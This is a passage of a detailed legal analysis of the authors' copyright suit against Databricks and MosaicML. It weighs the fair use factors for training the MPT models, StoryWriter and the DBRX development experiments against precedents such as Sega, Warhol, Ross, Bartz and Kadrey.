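None of the four statutory factors mentions human authorship. Judges can consider the argument because the Supreme Court, in the parody case *Campbell*, told them to weigh the factors together in light of the purposes of copyright. The argument can influence how much weight Judge Breyer gives to the purpose of the copying or to market harm, but it is hard to see how it could decide the case on its own.

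### The industry groups' reply

CCIA, AI Progress and NetChoice, which represent technology interests, respond that the authors mistake copyright's reward to authors for its purpose. They rely on *Twentieth Century Music v. Aiken*, a 1975 case in which the Supreme Court ruled for a restaurant owner who played the radio for customers. The Court explained that copyright secures authors a fair return, but as a means of giving the public more books, music and art. CCIA points out that the Court has said versions of this since at least 1932. The Court has also held that hard work alone does not earn a copyright.

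This is a good answer to the claim that rewarding authors is the Act's fundamental purpose, but a weaker answer to the claim that the reward matters. The Association of American Publishers cites *Mazer v. Stein* (1954), in which the Supreme Court described "encouragement of individual effort by personal gain" as the best way to advance public welfare. The two cases are easy to reconcile, because if paying authors is how the public gets its books, a use that stops authors from earning a living can harm the public as well.

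The groups also argue that fair use limits authors' rights, so the incentive to authors cannot be the test for it. Every fair use does take some control from the copyright owner, and some fair uses cost the owner money. But the fourth factor concerns the market for the work, and copyright gives authors their incentive through that market, so judges can't apply the statute while ignoring the incentive.

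The groups have a stronger argument about *Thaler*. The court decided only whether a machine could be the sole author of a registered work, and it expressly noted that requiring a human author does not prevent protection for works made with AI. Fair use was not at issue in that case, and in this lawsuit it concerns the books that went into the models, not the copyright status of the output. The authors can accept all of this and still cite the case for its definition of an author, but that definition does little to help them. Courts have found fair use in copying for image search and plagiarism detection, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation notes, and those tools did not need to produce any new copyrightable work. If a use can be fair when it creates no new authorship, the lack of a human author can't by itself make training unfair.

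The groups also argue that models do not write alone, because people use them as tools and supply the idea, the judgment and the editing. Their examples are scientists summarizing research, lawyers reviewing long case files, and writers revising drafts. They compare the models to the camera. In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), the Supreme Court upheld the copyright in a portrait photograph of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had chosen the pose, the costume and the lighting. The Electronic Frontier Foundation makes the same point and adds that the Copyright Office has registered more than 6,000 works made by people with AI.

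The registrations show that someone who works with AI can be an author, but not how much of the text that models produce has such an author. The Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone generally do not give users enough control to count as authors of the output.

MosaicML's own demonstration of StoryWriter, the new ending for *The Great Gatsby*, fits poorly with the tool argument, because it is hard to argue that the person who typed "Epilogue" made the creative decisions. But we can't infer from one demonstration how people normally used StoryWriter, much less how they used the general MPT models.

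CCIA and its allies also point out that educational publishers feared the photocopier and film studios feared the video recorder, yet publishing grew and home video became one of Hollywood's best sources of income. These comparisons are not very close, because a video recorder copies films but does not make new ones that compete with them. The camera is a better comparison because it did compete with portrait painters. But nobody had to copy thousands of paintings to build a camera, and the authors are suing over the copying of their books to train AI.

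The tool argument also has a gap that better evidence about users would not close. Even if a person carefully directed and edited every AI-assisted novel, so that each one had a human author, the five plaintiffs could still lose readers to those novels and would have the same complaint about their own incentive to write. CCIA answers that this is ordinary competition, and that copyright has never protected authors against it.

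At that point the argument no longer concerns whether machines can be authors. Judge Chhabria's warning followed the same reasoning, since he expected training to undermine the market for books and thus the incentive to write them. For that warning to help them much, the authors have to persuade Judge Breyer that the law counts this kind of market harm and that they have evidence of it.

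## The companies' case that training is fair use

Databricks and MosaicML want Judge Breyer to rule, without a trial, that copying books to train the MPT models was fair use. They rely heavily on the first fair use factor, the purpose and character of the use. Under the law firm Finnegan's reading of *Kadrey*, the authors will probably have to win decisively on market harm if he finds the training highly transformative.

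### What the companies say the models are for

The companies present the MPT models as research tools. According to CCIA's brief, which cites their motion by page, MosaicML's founders wanted to reduce the cost and computing power needed for training. MosaicML gave the models away and published their code and weights for developers and researchers, not consumers.

In the companies' account, the books were material for training a model, which has a different purpose from a novel. In a passage that the Association of American Publishers quotes, the companies wrote that training needs "a massive, varied, and accurate textual corpus" so that a model can respond usefully to many kinds of prompts. They cite the authors' own testimony that novels exist to entertain readers, make them think and draw them into a story, and nobody opens a file of seven billion model weights for those reasons.

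CCIA also lists many things people do with open models, such as analyzing clinical trials, translating less common languages and detecting financial fraud. The list shows that language models in general have many uses, but it is weaker evidence about the MPT models, because CCIA names nobody who used one for any of these purposes. Uses that other people found later are also weak evidence of why MosaicML copied novels in April 2023.

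Giving the models away probably helps the companies only a little, because MosaicML sold a training platform and a good free model advertised it. But the Supreme Court has said that commercial motives matter less when a use is more transformative, and in *Google v. Oracle* it found Google's copying fair even though Google had made a great deal of money from it.

### How learning patterns differs from reading

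A person reads a novel to follow the story, whereas MosaicML's software used the same text to adjust a model's weights. Citing the companies' motion, CCIA describes the result as "statistical parameters that no author owns and no human can even read". It also argues that a company that only wanted to supply existing novels would build a searchable database, which would cost far less than training a model.

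The point about cost is good. Unreadability is a weak argument because a compressed copy of a novel is also unreadable and is still a copy. It matters more whether someone can recover the book.

The companies say that nobody can get the text of the books out of their models. The Association of American Publishers objects that the test behind this claim was "not a realistic simulation", quoting a declaration by a witness named Evans that the companies filed with their own motion. That description could hurt or help the companies, depending on how the test was unrealistic. In *Kadrey*, Meta's expert used adversarial prompts, which are designed to make a model reveal its training data, and could not get more than about 50 words of any plaintiff's book. Ordinary users do not write such prompts, which made Meta's result more convincing. The publishers' objection is weak if Evans did something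 similar, but serious if Evans used prompts less likely to extract text than those a determined user would write.

Law professor Matthew Sag (2026) filed *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* in separate litigation against OpenAI in New York. Sag argues that courts should judge whether a use is transformative by a model's outputs "under realistic conditions". Under that approach, a passage that only an expert could extract would matter little.

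The publishers also cite two 2026 studies in which researchers found that commercial models had memorized long passages of books. Neither is direct evidence about MosaicML's models, which are older and much smaller than today's leading ones. Models mostly memorize text that is repeated many times in their training, and the main training run for MPT-7B went through the books about once. There is more doubt about StoryWriter, because MosaicML never published how many times that model was trained on the fiction.

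Judge Alsup in *Bartz* compared a model to a reader who wants to become a writer. That comparison helps AI companies, but it fits poorly with the argument that training is nothing like reading, because someone who reads novels to learn how to write them pays close attention to the writing.

### The precedents for copying to build something new

The argument for the companies draws on four older cases in which courts excused copying that led to a new product:

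| Case | What the defendant copied | What it built | What users saw of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sega v. Accolade* (Ninth Circuit, 1992) | Sega's game programs | Its own games for Sega's console | Almost nothing |
| *Sony v. Connectix* (Ninth Circuit, 2000) | The PlayStation's built-in software | A program for playing PlayStation games on a computer | Nothing |
| *Authors Guild v. Google* (Second Circuit, 2015) | Tens of millions of books | A search tool and a tool for tracking word use over time | Short snippets |
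| *Google v. Oracle* (Supreme Court, 2021) | About 11,500 lines of Java code | The Android phone system | The copied lines, for programmers to use |

The two Ninth Circuit cases matter most because they bind Judge Breyer. In one, Accolade wanted to sell games for Sega's console. To find out how the console and its games worked together, Accolade's engineers had to copy Sega's programs and translate them into a form people could read. The court excused the copying because it was the only way to reach ideas and functions that copyright does not protect. By the same argument, MosaicML copied novels to get at the patterns of English, which nobody owns.

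*Connectix* also helps the companies because it shows that copying can be fair even when the resulting product has much the same purpose as the original. Connectix's program did the same job as the PlayStation and competed with it directly. The Ninth Circuit called the program only "modestly transformative" but still held the copying fair.

But both cases were about software. A person could not see how Sega's program worked without copying it, whereas anyone can learn the ideas in *Ghost Walk* by reading it. The companies can correctly answer that they can't train a model on text without copying it, but that changes the argument. MosaicML had to copy because of the kind of product it chose to build, while Accolade had to copy because of how Sega distributed its programs.

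*Authors Guild v. Google* is closer on the facts, since Google scanned whole books without permission. The publishers point out that Google's tools gave people information about the books or helped them find books, and that a model does neither when it writes a story. They also stress that Google permanently hid one page in ten and one snippet on every page, so that nobody could piece a book together. Even with these precautions, the court thought the case tested the boundaries of fair use. CCIA calls AI training the "natural technological evolution" of these earlier tools, but none of them produced new prose. I don't expect the Google case to settle the question alone.

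### What *Warhol* changed

The authors answer these cases with *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*. Lynn Goldsmith photographed the musician Prince in 1981, and Andy Warhol later made a series of portraits from her photograph. In 2016, after Prince died, the foundation that owns Warhol's works licensed one of the portraits to a magazine publisher for $10,000. Goldsmith also licensed photographs of Prince to magazines. The Supreme Court decided the first factor in Goldsmith's favor because both pictures served as magazine illustrations of Prince, and Warhol's new style was not enough to justify the copying.

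According to CCIA, the authors read *Warhol* to mean that a use is not transformative if the resulting technology can produce the same general kind of work as the originals, unless the copying has an independent justification. CCIA answers that the Court was comparing two nearly identical uses, and that a novel and a file of weights are not similar in that way. It also notes that the Court discussed *Google v. Oracle* in that decision as an example of copying for a different purpose.

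The Copyright Alliance (2026), a group that represents copyright owners, argues in the OpenAI litigation that *Warhol* significantly undermines the fair use decisions AI developers cite. But a trial judge in the Ninth Circuit must follow that court's earlier decisions unless a later Supreme Court ruling is clearly irreconcilable with them. That would be hard to show for *Sega* and *Connectix*, because the Supreme Court cited both in *Oracle* and did not reject *Oracle* in *Warhol*. *Warhol* is therefore more likely to affect how Judge Breyer applies the older cases than to stop him from applying them.

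Whether training is transformative depends a lot on how broadly one describes its purpose. If the purpose is to calculate weights, training on any book is transformative, whatever the model is for, but nobody calculates weights for their own sake. The publishers describe the purpose as "to communicate content that informs, educates, and entertains". Training would never be transformative under that description, but it also covers nearly everything that anyone writes, including the parodies and criticism that fair use clearly protects. *Warhol* supports a description between these two, because the Court looked at a specific use of a specific picture.

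### The publishers' argument about expression

The publishers argue that AI companies want books for their expression. They say copyright protects an author's choice and ordering of words, which is the same "structure of language" that the companies say training captures. They add that EleutherAI, which assembled The Pile, praised books as invaluable for "coherent storytelling".

This argument moves too quickly from one author's words to language in general. O'Nan owns the sentences in *Last Night at the Lobster*, but not the grammar they follow or the habit of putting a verb near its subject. A model probably retains mostly general patterns like these from a single pass over a novel.

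The publishers have a good reply to CCIA's description of training as "non-expressive" copying. The software learns from the exact words in their exact order, so a random list of the same words would be useless for training, and well-written text makes a better model.

But the companies do not need to win this point. A parodist also copies a song for its expression, and the copying can be fair because the parody has a different purpose. In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria held that Meta's training was highly transformative even though he found that its models depended on high-quality expression.

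The publishers' other main argument is that the companies have not justified using any particular book. They quote Justice Kennedy's concurrence in *Campbell*, which would have limited fair use to works "whose very subject is the original composition". A parody has to borrow from the song it mocks, but a language model has no special need for *Like a Love Story*. But no other justice joined that opinion, and the limit does not fit software cases such as the one over Android, which copied from Java without commenting on it. The argument is stronger as a reading of *Warhol*, in which the Court asked for a particularly compelling justification when the new use is very similar to the typical use of the original.

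Both sides claim to be defending existing law. The Electronic Frontier Foundation warns Judge Breyer against adding new limits for new technology, which it says is Congress's job. The publishers answer that Congress wrote authors' rights broadly so that they would cover new technology, and that excusing AI training would change the law.

For now, the companies have more recent authority on their side. Whitford (2026) reported in *US copyright owners seek fresh take on transformative fair use*, a September article for the legal news service MLex, that copyright owners were still seeking the first federal ruling that training a generative model is not transformative. The owners argue that the technology can replace the works it was trained on, though they do not deny that it also has new uses.

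### StoryWriter as the hardest model to defend

The companies' main account fits the general models, MPT-7B and MPT-30B, fairly well, but it is a poor fit for StoryWriter, which was fine-tuned on novels. The publishers quote MosaicML's description of StoryWriter as a model for reading and writing stories and conclude that "the purpose is plainly the same".

That is a little too simple, because people read a novel but use StoryWriter to write one. In *Warhol*, the Court compared one picture with another, so the decision doesn't directly settle how to treat a tool that makes pictures. *Connectix* suggests that copying a product to build a tool can be fair use even when the tool competes with that product. But people used Connectix's program to play games that Sony and other companies had already sold them, while StoryWriter produces new stories that readers could choose over the authors' own.

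The companies could instead argue that StoryWriter was valuable as a demonstration of very long inputs. CCIA takes this approach in the part of its brief on transformative use, where it praises MosaicML's work on long inputs without naming StoryWriter. If MosaicML had used novels only because they were long, the companies could argue that the novels' content as stories was incidental. That is hard to believe, because MosaicML named the model StoryWriter.

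The publishers add that StoryWriter can write sequels and other derivative works (works based on an existing one), which only the copyright owner may authorize. An unauthorized epilogue to *The Great Gatsby*, which MosaicML used for its demonstration, might well infringe if the novel were still in copyright. But one continuation of a public-domain novel shows only that the model can attempt a sequel. A readable continuation of a book by Makkai or Reynolds would be much better evidence that the model can replace their work. The publishers say that the quality of a given output does not change its purpose. They are right, but nobody will buy an incoherent sequel instead of a good one.

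The companies have the better argument on MPT-7B and MPT-30B, and the authors have the better one on StoryWriter. Judge Breyer does not have to treat the models alike. In *Warhol*, the Supreme Court ruled only on the 2016 magazine license and expressed no view on the rest of the Prince series. StoryWriter had its own download and its own fine-tuning run, so he could fairly easily consider that copying by itself. MosaicML's description of StoryWriter, read in the authors' favor, makes it harder for the companies to win completely.

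### Creative works, copied whole

The second factor, the nature of the copyrighted work, and the third, the amount taken, get much less attention. CCIA, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the publishers all filed briefs without a section on either.

The second fair use factor, the nature of the copyrighted work, should favor the authors because they are novelists. *Google v. Oracle* does little to help the companies on this factor. The Supreme Court began its analysis in that case with the nature of the work and found that the copied code was further from the core of copyright than most programs are, whereas fiction is close to that core.

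The companies' best argument is that they used only the unprotected patterns in the novels. Meta made a version of this argument in *Kadrey*, but Judge Chhabria rejected it because the statistics a model learns come from word order, word choice and syntax, which are how writers express their ideas. The companies can also point out that the authors had already published their books, since courts give unpublished work extra protection.

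In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup also counted the second factor, the nature of the work, against Anthropic. His *Order on Fair Use* lists four novels by Andrea Bartz, but the other two authors in that case wrote non-fiction. All five Mosaic plaintiffs write fiction, so they have a somewhat stronger claim on this factor than the *Bartz* group had. The advantage may be small, because the Second Circuit observed in *Authors Guild v. Google* that this factor has rarely played a significant part in fair use disputes.

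The companies' position on the third factor, the amount copied, is stronger than their copying of entire books suggests. Courts ask whether the amount was reasonable for the purpose. Accolade copied whole programs and Google scanned whole books, and both won. In the Google case, the court cared less about how much Google had copied than about how much it showed the public. Judge Chhabria reasoned in *Kadrey* that a whole book trains a model better than half of one. That reasoning applies especially to StoryWriter, which MosaicML built to follow a story over tens of thousands of words.

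The third fair use factor concerns how much of each book a company took, not how many books it used, because the statute compares the portion used with "the copyrighted work as a whole". One remaining objection is that MosaicML could have trained on fewer books, or only on books in the public domain. That may well be right, and it bears on whether the copying was justified, but not on the third factor.

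The other objection is that MosaicML made many copies as it moved the text between cloud services and training machines. Sony made a similar complaint in *Connectix*, that the engineers had copied its software more often than they needed to. The Ninth Circuit replied that the method had to be necessary, not the number of copies. Judge Breyer will probably say the same about MosaicML's intermediate copies if he accepts the training as fair. If he does not, the companies will find it hard to win the third factor, because how much copying is reasonable depends on its purpose.

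### Why Thomson Reuters beat Ross

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross* is the main example of an AI developer losing on fair use. Thomson Reuters writes headnotes for Westlaw, its legal research service. Ross wanted to build a rival service that would answer lawyers' questions with passages from court decisions. It asked Thomson Reuters for a license and was turned down. Ross then bought about 25,000 question-and-answer memos that another company had written using the headnotes, and trained its search tool on them.

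Judge Bibas held that this was not transformative because Ross had used the headnotes to build a competitor to the service they came from. He also refused to extend *Sega*, *Connectix* and *Oracle* to Ross, reasoning that those cases involved computer code, which had to be copied to reach the underlying ideas, while Ross did not need to copy the headnotes to reach theirs.

The three rulings on AI training divide the factors in different ways:

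| Factor | *Ross* | *Bartz*, on training | *Kadrey* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | Thomson Reuters | Anthropic | Meta |
| Nature of the work | Ross | The authors | The authors |
| Amount taken | Ross | Anthropic | Meta |
| Market effect | Thomson Reuters | Anthropic | Meta |
| **Winner on fair use** | **Thomson Reuters** | **Anthropic** | **Meta** |

In all three cases, the side that won on the purpose of the use also won on market effect and on fair use overall, while the side that won on the nature of the work lost overall. Three cases is a small sample, but the results fit the usual view that the first and fourth factors, purpose and market effect, decide most fair use disputes.

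The authors can use Bibas's reading of the software cases. If *Sega* and *Connectix* apply only to code that people cannot understand without copying, the companies lose their best binding precedents. The rest of the decision is less useful to the authors. Bibas noted that "only non-generative AI is before me today", and Ross wanted Westlaw's customers, whereas MosaicML did not sell novels. StoryWriter again comes closest to what Ross did, since MosaicML used fiction to make a model that could write more fiction.

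Bibas normally sits on the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, but he decided *Ross* as a visiting trial judge, so the opinion has only a trial court's authority. Ross appealed to the Third Circuit, and Chat GPT Is Eating the World listed the appeal as pending when it reported the Mosaic motions. None of the August briefs from CCIA, the Electronic Frontier Foundation or the publishers cites *Ross*.

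A Third Circuit opinion can carry more weight with Judge Breyer than Bibas's trial opinion does, but it cannot bind a court in California. If the opinion relied on Ross's direct competition with Westlaw, it would be easy to distinguish from a suit over general language models. It would help the authors more if it limited the software cases to software, though Judge Breyer would still have to reconcile that reasoning with the Ninth Circuit's decisions in *Sega* and *Connectix*.

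## Whether copying books while developing DBRX counts

The core of the direct infringement claim against Databricks itself is the allegation that it copied the authors' books while it was still working out how to build DBRX. The authors do not allege that their books were in the data Databricks used to train the final version of the model.

Databricks trained DBRX on 12 trillion tokens, twelve times as many as for MPT-7B, and admits that it has never publicly identified the data. During discovery, the companies formally stated that they had not trained DBRX on Books3 or RedPajama-Books. If that is true, they could only have used the books in earlier experiments.

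### How an ablation study works

The most likely experiment is an ablation study, in which a developer trains small models with and without some of the data to measure what that data adds. The authors mentioned these studies in their complaint, and Databricks admitted in its answer that developers may run them during research. The public filings do not confirm that Databricks ran one on books, because the passages about what it did are redacted.

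A test of books might go like this:

1. The developer picks a small model and a fixed number of training tokens.
2. It trains one version of the model on a mix of text that includes books.
3. It trains a second version without the books, adding more web pages or other text so that both versions get the same number of tokens.
4. It gives both versions the same tests, such as questions about long passages. The difference in their scores is an estimate of what the books contributed.

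Small differences can be due to chance, so a careful developer repeats the comparison.

These tests are cheap. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so a model with one billion weights, trained on 20 billion tokens, would need about 1/350 of the computation that MosaicML used for MPT-7B. At the same prices, it would cost less than $600. TechCrunch reported that Databricks spent $10 million on DBRX, so it makes sense to find out which data helps before starting the main run.

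Books are an obvious thing to test because they are long and well written but legally risky. If a small model trained without books does just as well, the developer can leave them out. A developer may also include books only to compare a new data mix with a previous one that contained them. Either way, it can delete the small models afterwards and keep only the scores.

A test like this may not use every book in a dataset. If books made up 3% of the 20 billion tokens, as they did for MPT-7B, the test would need about 4,600 average novels, or roughly one in 40 of the books in Books3. The five authors would therefore have to show that the sample included their own novels, or that Databricks copied the whole dataset to draw the sample.

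### How the claim changed from training to development

The authors' first complaints did not mention DBRX. In spring 2025 the authors asked for documents about it. They argued that they had accused the companies of continuing to copy their books and that the former MosaicML team had built DBRX. The companies replied that plaintiffs need a claim before they can demand evidence for it. The companies had already handed over more than 40 terabytes of data in response to requests about the MPT models. In May, Magistrate Judge Cisneros ruled that DBRX was relevant.

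The authors then asked to add a direct infringement claim against Databricks. In *Order Granting Leave to Amend* (2025), Judge Breyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the claim, although he found that they had no good excuse for waiting fourteen months after the model's release. He also warned that the new allegations might be insufficient.

Judge Breyer dismissed the claim on 19 August 2025. The authors had inferred from the MPT models and from employees' public remarks that Databricks must have used pirated books again. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Breyer grants Mosaic ML's partial motion to dismiss copyright claims* (2025), the judge said they gave no facts about "what materials Databricks actually used to train the DBRX models". He did not let them use discovery to look for those facts, but they could bring the claim again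 if evidence on the surviving claims revealed some.

In September 2025, Judge Eumi Lee of the same district took a similar view. She dismissed claims over ten Google models because the plaintiffs had not connected their works to those models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Wins Partial Victory in AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2025).

After the August dismissal, Magistrate Judge Cisneros refused the authors' requests for DBRX's training data. But the companies were still producing documents about the MPT models and other matters, and the authors found enough in them to try again. Their motion of November 2025, *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion to Modify Scheduling Order*, cites employees' messages from August and December 2023 and something that Jonathan Frankle, by then chief AI scientist at Databricks, wrote on 10 March 2024, two days after the first lawsuit and 17 days before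 Databricks announced DBRX. Another item concerns what employees did after Hugging Face took down Books3. Redactions hide nearly all the content, though Databricks quoted the authors as saying the company "stored and used" certain datasets.

In June 2025 the authors alleged that Databricks and MosaicML had copied their books "to train the DBRX models". By January 2026 they alleged instead that the companies had copied the books while developing DBRX. This is a weaker accusation about DBRX, but it should be much easier to prove.

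The companies moved to dismiss again, and on 21 April 2026 Judge Breyer of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California denied the motion. He found that the authors had now tied the alleged copying to DBRX. He added that deciding how remote the copying was from the model would require evidence, and that the companies "may ultimately prevail on this issue".

Bloomberg Law's *Databricks Fails to Shake Authors' AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2026) described this as a ruling that the authors had sufficient evidence. That overstates the ruling, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes the factual allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a claim.

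In their answer three weeks later, the companies admitted to certain redacted activities but denied "that such activities were part of DBRX development". They had not said this so plainly in April, when they had to base their arguments on the authors' version of events. So the parties now disagree about a fact as well as the law.

### Whether the copy infringes, and whether DBRX is tied to it

The companies argue that copying in early development is too "attenuated" (remote) from DBRX as a product. The authors answer that it is still copying, whatever the stage. These arguments mostly address different questions.

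The authors have a strong argument that Databricks infringed by making a test copy, because the right of reproduction covers making a copy, whatever product results. The Ninth Circuit settled this in *Sega v. Accolade*. Accolade argued that the copies its engineers made while studying Sega's programs could not infringe unless its finished games were similar to Sega's. The court disagreed, holding that copying at an intermediate stage can infringe whether or not the final product does. Accolade won only because the court then found the copying to be fair use.

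The other question is whether the released model has any real connection to the copy. The answer depends on what Databricks did:

| What Databricks did with a novel | Does it need a defense such as fair use? | Is DBRX tied to the copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained DBRX on it (not alleged in the present claim) | Yes | Yes, directly |
| Trained a test model on it and used the result to choose data for DBRX | Yes | Only through that choice |
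| Trained a test model on it for some other project | Yes | No |
| Left it in storage where MosaicML had put it | Probably not for direct infringement | No |

The last row matters because the authors say Databricks "stored and used" datasets. Moving a file to new storage or loading it into a training run makes a copy, but keeping a file that someone else made does not.

The second row is the hardest case. The test model had its own weights, so DBRX would contain nothing learned from the novel's text. But Databricks would have learned something useful from copying the novel, even if it learned that it didn't need novels. A document showing that a test on books changed the data for DBRX would be strong evidence of a connection. Overlapping dates and staff are weaker evidence, because a large AI team usually has several projects going at once.

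The authors can prove that Databricks infringed without connecting a copy made for a test to DBRX, but their claim would be worth much less. They need that connection to seek a share of any profits from DBRX or to argue that text from DBRX competes with their novels.

The claim may also matter less to Databricks than it seems, because the companies admit that Databricks took on MosaicML's assets and liabilities after the purchase. Databricks may therefore have to pay for the copying behind the MPT models even if it never copied a book itself.

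### What the June motions could settle

Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation* says the cross-motions concern infringement and fair use, and mentions no separate request about DBRX. Rule 56 requires each side to identify the claims, or parts of claims, on which it wants judgment, so if neither motion covers the copies made while developing DBRX, that part of the case will normally go to trial.

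If the authors' motion is limited to acquiring and distributing the books, it could still apply to Databricks, as long as the evidence shows that the company obtained its own copies. Judge Breyer would not have to decide whether DBRX is an infringing model, or even whether the copies had anything to do with DBRX.

A ruling that MosaicML's training of the MPT models was fair use would not resolve the direct claim against Databricks, because that claim concerns different copies, made later and perhaps for a different purpose. To defeat that claim at summary judgment, the companies must show either that Databricks made no copies of the authors' books or that any copies it made were fair use.

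The dispute over whether the redacted activities were part of DBRX development could go to a jury if the documents and testimony conflict. But Judge Breyer may not need to resolve it. If he thinks the project a research copy belonged to doesn't affect whether the copy is fair use, the dispute is not material to whether Databricks infringed.

### Whether a research copy is easier to excuse

*Judge Breyer denies motion to dismiss in lawsuit v. Databricks and Mosaic* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) calls the companies' position an "experimental use argument". Copyright law has no general exemption for experiments, so in practice this has to be a fair use argument.

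Databricks has a reasonably good fair use defense for this copying. Section 107 lists research among its examples of purposes that can be fair. A test model that never leaves the company cannot write a competing novel for anyone, so the authors would have trouble showing that it took any of their readers. CCIA argues that courts protect transformative uses "even when the development process involves large-scale reproduction of copyrighted material". *Sony v. Connectix* supports this, because the Ninth Circuit excused copies that engineers made while building and debugging their program.

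Commercial research does not always qualify as fair use, though. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the Second Circuit ruled against an oil company whose scientists photocopied journal articles for their research files. The court gave weight to the license fees that the publishers lost. The decision does not bind Judge Breyer, and the scientists used the articles in the ordinary way, by reading them, whereas an ablation study measures how a body of text affects a model.

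The companies' two arguments are also in tension. The more they separate the test from DBRX to show that the copying was too remote, the less they can rely on the public benefits of the model the testing helped build to show that the copying was fair. They would then have to justify the copying more by the value of the test alone, and a test whose results stayed inside Databricks did little for the public. The authors could add that Databricks might have tested the effect of books with licensed or public-domain novels. This objection is weaker if the purpose was to compare a new mix with the old MPT data, because the comparison would then need the same books.

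A short-lived test copy probably has a slightly better claim to fair use than a copy used to train a released model, mainly because it threatens the market for novels less. It has a much better claim than the copy MosaicML used to build StoryWriter. That advantage shrinks if Databricks kept the books after the test, as Anthropic did with its library of pirated books in *Bartz*. Husch Blackwell's *Recent Decisions Clarify Fair Use Doctrine in AI Context* explains that Judge Alsup let the claims over those books go to trial. If Databricks similarly held on to Books3, its earlier experiment on the dataset would do little to excuse the copies it kept making.

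## Whether books from a pirate library can be fairly used

Even if Judge Breyer decides that training a language model on novels is fair use, he still has to decide whether that excuses downloading them from a pirated collection. If the download is just the first step of training, it has the same purpose and is probably fair use too. But the companies would have to justify taking free copies of novels that were on sale if the download counts as a separate use.

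Two judges in the district where this case is being heard disagreed about whether books from a pirate library can be fairly used, ruling within two days of each other in June 2025. Both cases involved Books3, the dataset that MosaicML downloaded.

### How Anthropic built its library

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the maker of the Claude models. Judge Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* describes how co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3 in early 2021, knowing that its 196,640 books were pirated. Anthropic then took at least five million copies from Library Genesis and two million from the Pirate Library Mirror, two much larger pirate collections. It put them in what it called a "research library" and planned to keep them forever.

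In 2024 Anthropic hired the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project and began spending many millions of dollars on print books, often used ones. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. Anthropic also kept the pirated files, including those it had decided not to train on.

Anthropic argued that all this copying had one purpose, training. Judge Alsup disagreed. Following *Warhol*, he looked at each use separately, and at what Anthropic did with the books instead of what it intended. In this table, "for" means that a factor favored Anthropic:

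| Copies | Purpose | Nature of the work | Amount taken | Market effect | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies used to train models | For | Against | For | For | Fair use |
| Scans of print books it had bought | For | Slightly against | For | Neutral | Fair use |
| Pirated copies in the library | Against | Against | Against | Against | Not fair use |
| Library copies reproduced for other purposes | – | – | – | – | Undecided |

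Judge Alsup called Anthropic's training "exceedingly transformative", even though he assumed, as the authors claimed, that the models had memorized their books. It mattered to him that Anthropic ran filters between the model and its users, and that the authors did not allege any infringing output. MosaicML can't rely on such filters because it published its models' weights for anyone to run, so it has to show that the models themselves don't reproduce the books' text.

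The scans were fair use for a narrower reason. Anthropic had paid for each print copy, replaced it with one file, and shared that file with nobody outside the company. Saving space and making the text searchable were enough to justify the scans, whether or not Anthropic later trained on them.

That excuse did not apply to the pirated library. Anthropic had taken books it could have bought, which displaced demand "copy for copy". Anthropic argued that it could have bought used books, which earn authors nothing, but Judge Alsup answered that it had not done so. Buying a copy later would not erase the infringement, though it might affect the damages.

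### The question Judge Alsup left open

The Mosaic authors rely on a passage in which Judge Alsup doubted "that any accused infringer could ever meet its burden" of showing that a fair use required taking a book from a pirate site when the book was lawfully available. He called such copying "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the copier immediately used the file for a transformative purpose and then discarded it.

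But he added that he "need not decide this case on that rule". Anthropic had kept pirated books that it never meant to train on again, so he could reject its fair use defense for the library without deciding whether fair use protects a company that downloads a pirated book, trains on it and deletes it.

Lawyers call a remark like this dictum, meaning that the judge did not need it to reach the result. No part of Judge Alsup's order binds Judge Breyer, so that label matters less here than it would for an appeals court's opinion, and less than Judge Alsup's reasons.

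He pointed out that in the cases AI companies cite, the defendants had not used a pirate source to get something they could have bought. In *Sega*, the engineers bought game cartridges before copying them, and he understood that *Connectix* also started with a purchased copy. He wrote that neither decision gave the copier an "artificial head start" by excusing the initial copy. Google scanned books that libraries already owned. In *Perfect 10 v. Amazon*, a Ninth Circuit case about image search, Google's software copied some pirated pictures, but only because it was indexing the websites that displayed them.

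These differences are real, but they don't prove his rule, because a court that excuses copying from a purchased cartridge has not decided whether it would excuse copying from a stolen one.

### Whether the purpose of training carries back to the download

In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria, also of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, agreed that downloading a book and training on it are different uses, but held that a court must judge the download by its ultimate purpose. Because Meta's training was transformative, he wrote, "so too was Meta's downloading of those books". He expressly noted that this was contrary to Judge Alsup's order.

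In his view, calling the download piracy assumes the answer, because a fair use analysis is meant to determine whether the copying was unlawful. He took the same approach to a download Meta made only to test whether the books were worth training on, which he considered a reasonable first step. He did not require Meta to make as few copies as possible.

The source could still matter to him if the download helped the pirates, for instance by earning them advertising money. The *Kadrey* authors had no evidence of that. The Mosaic authors may have trouble finding any. Hugging Face offered Books3 at the time, and if MosaicML downloaded it there, the pirate library behind Books3 probably gained nothing.

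The judges also disagreed about how much a lost sale matters. Judge Chhabria thought that losing isolated sales to AI developers could not outweigh such a transformative use. Judge Alsup asked what would happen if the law let anyone with a transformative purpose take a book without paying. If only AI developers could do this, a novelist would lose few sales, because there are not many of them. But reviewers, researchers and students can also have transformative purposes, and together they buy a lot of books. Anthropic's own lawyer told Judge Alsup that a research purpose does not let someone "go and take any textbook you want".

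Judge Chhabria did not clearly explain how to confine his reasoning to AI training. His example is a researcher who downloads from a pirate library to write about pirate libraries. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, borrowing from a leading copyright treatise, gives the example of a reporter who lies to get a politician's private writings. Both examples are persuasive, but neither resolves Judge Alsup's doubt, which was about books that were lawfully available. The reporter could not have bought the politician's writings, and Judge Chhabria acknowledged that his researcher had fewer alternatives than Meta.

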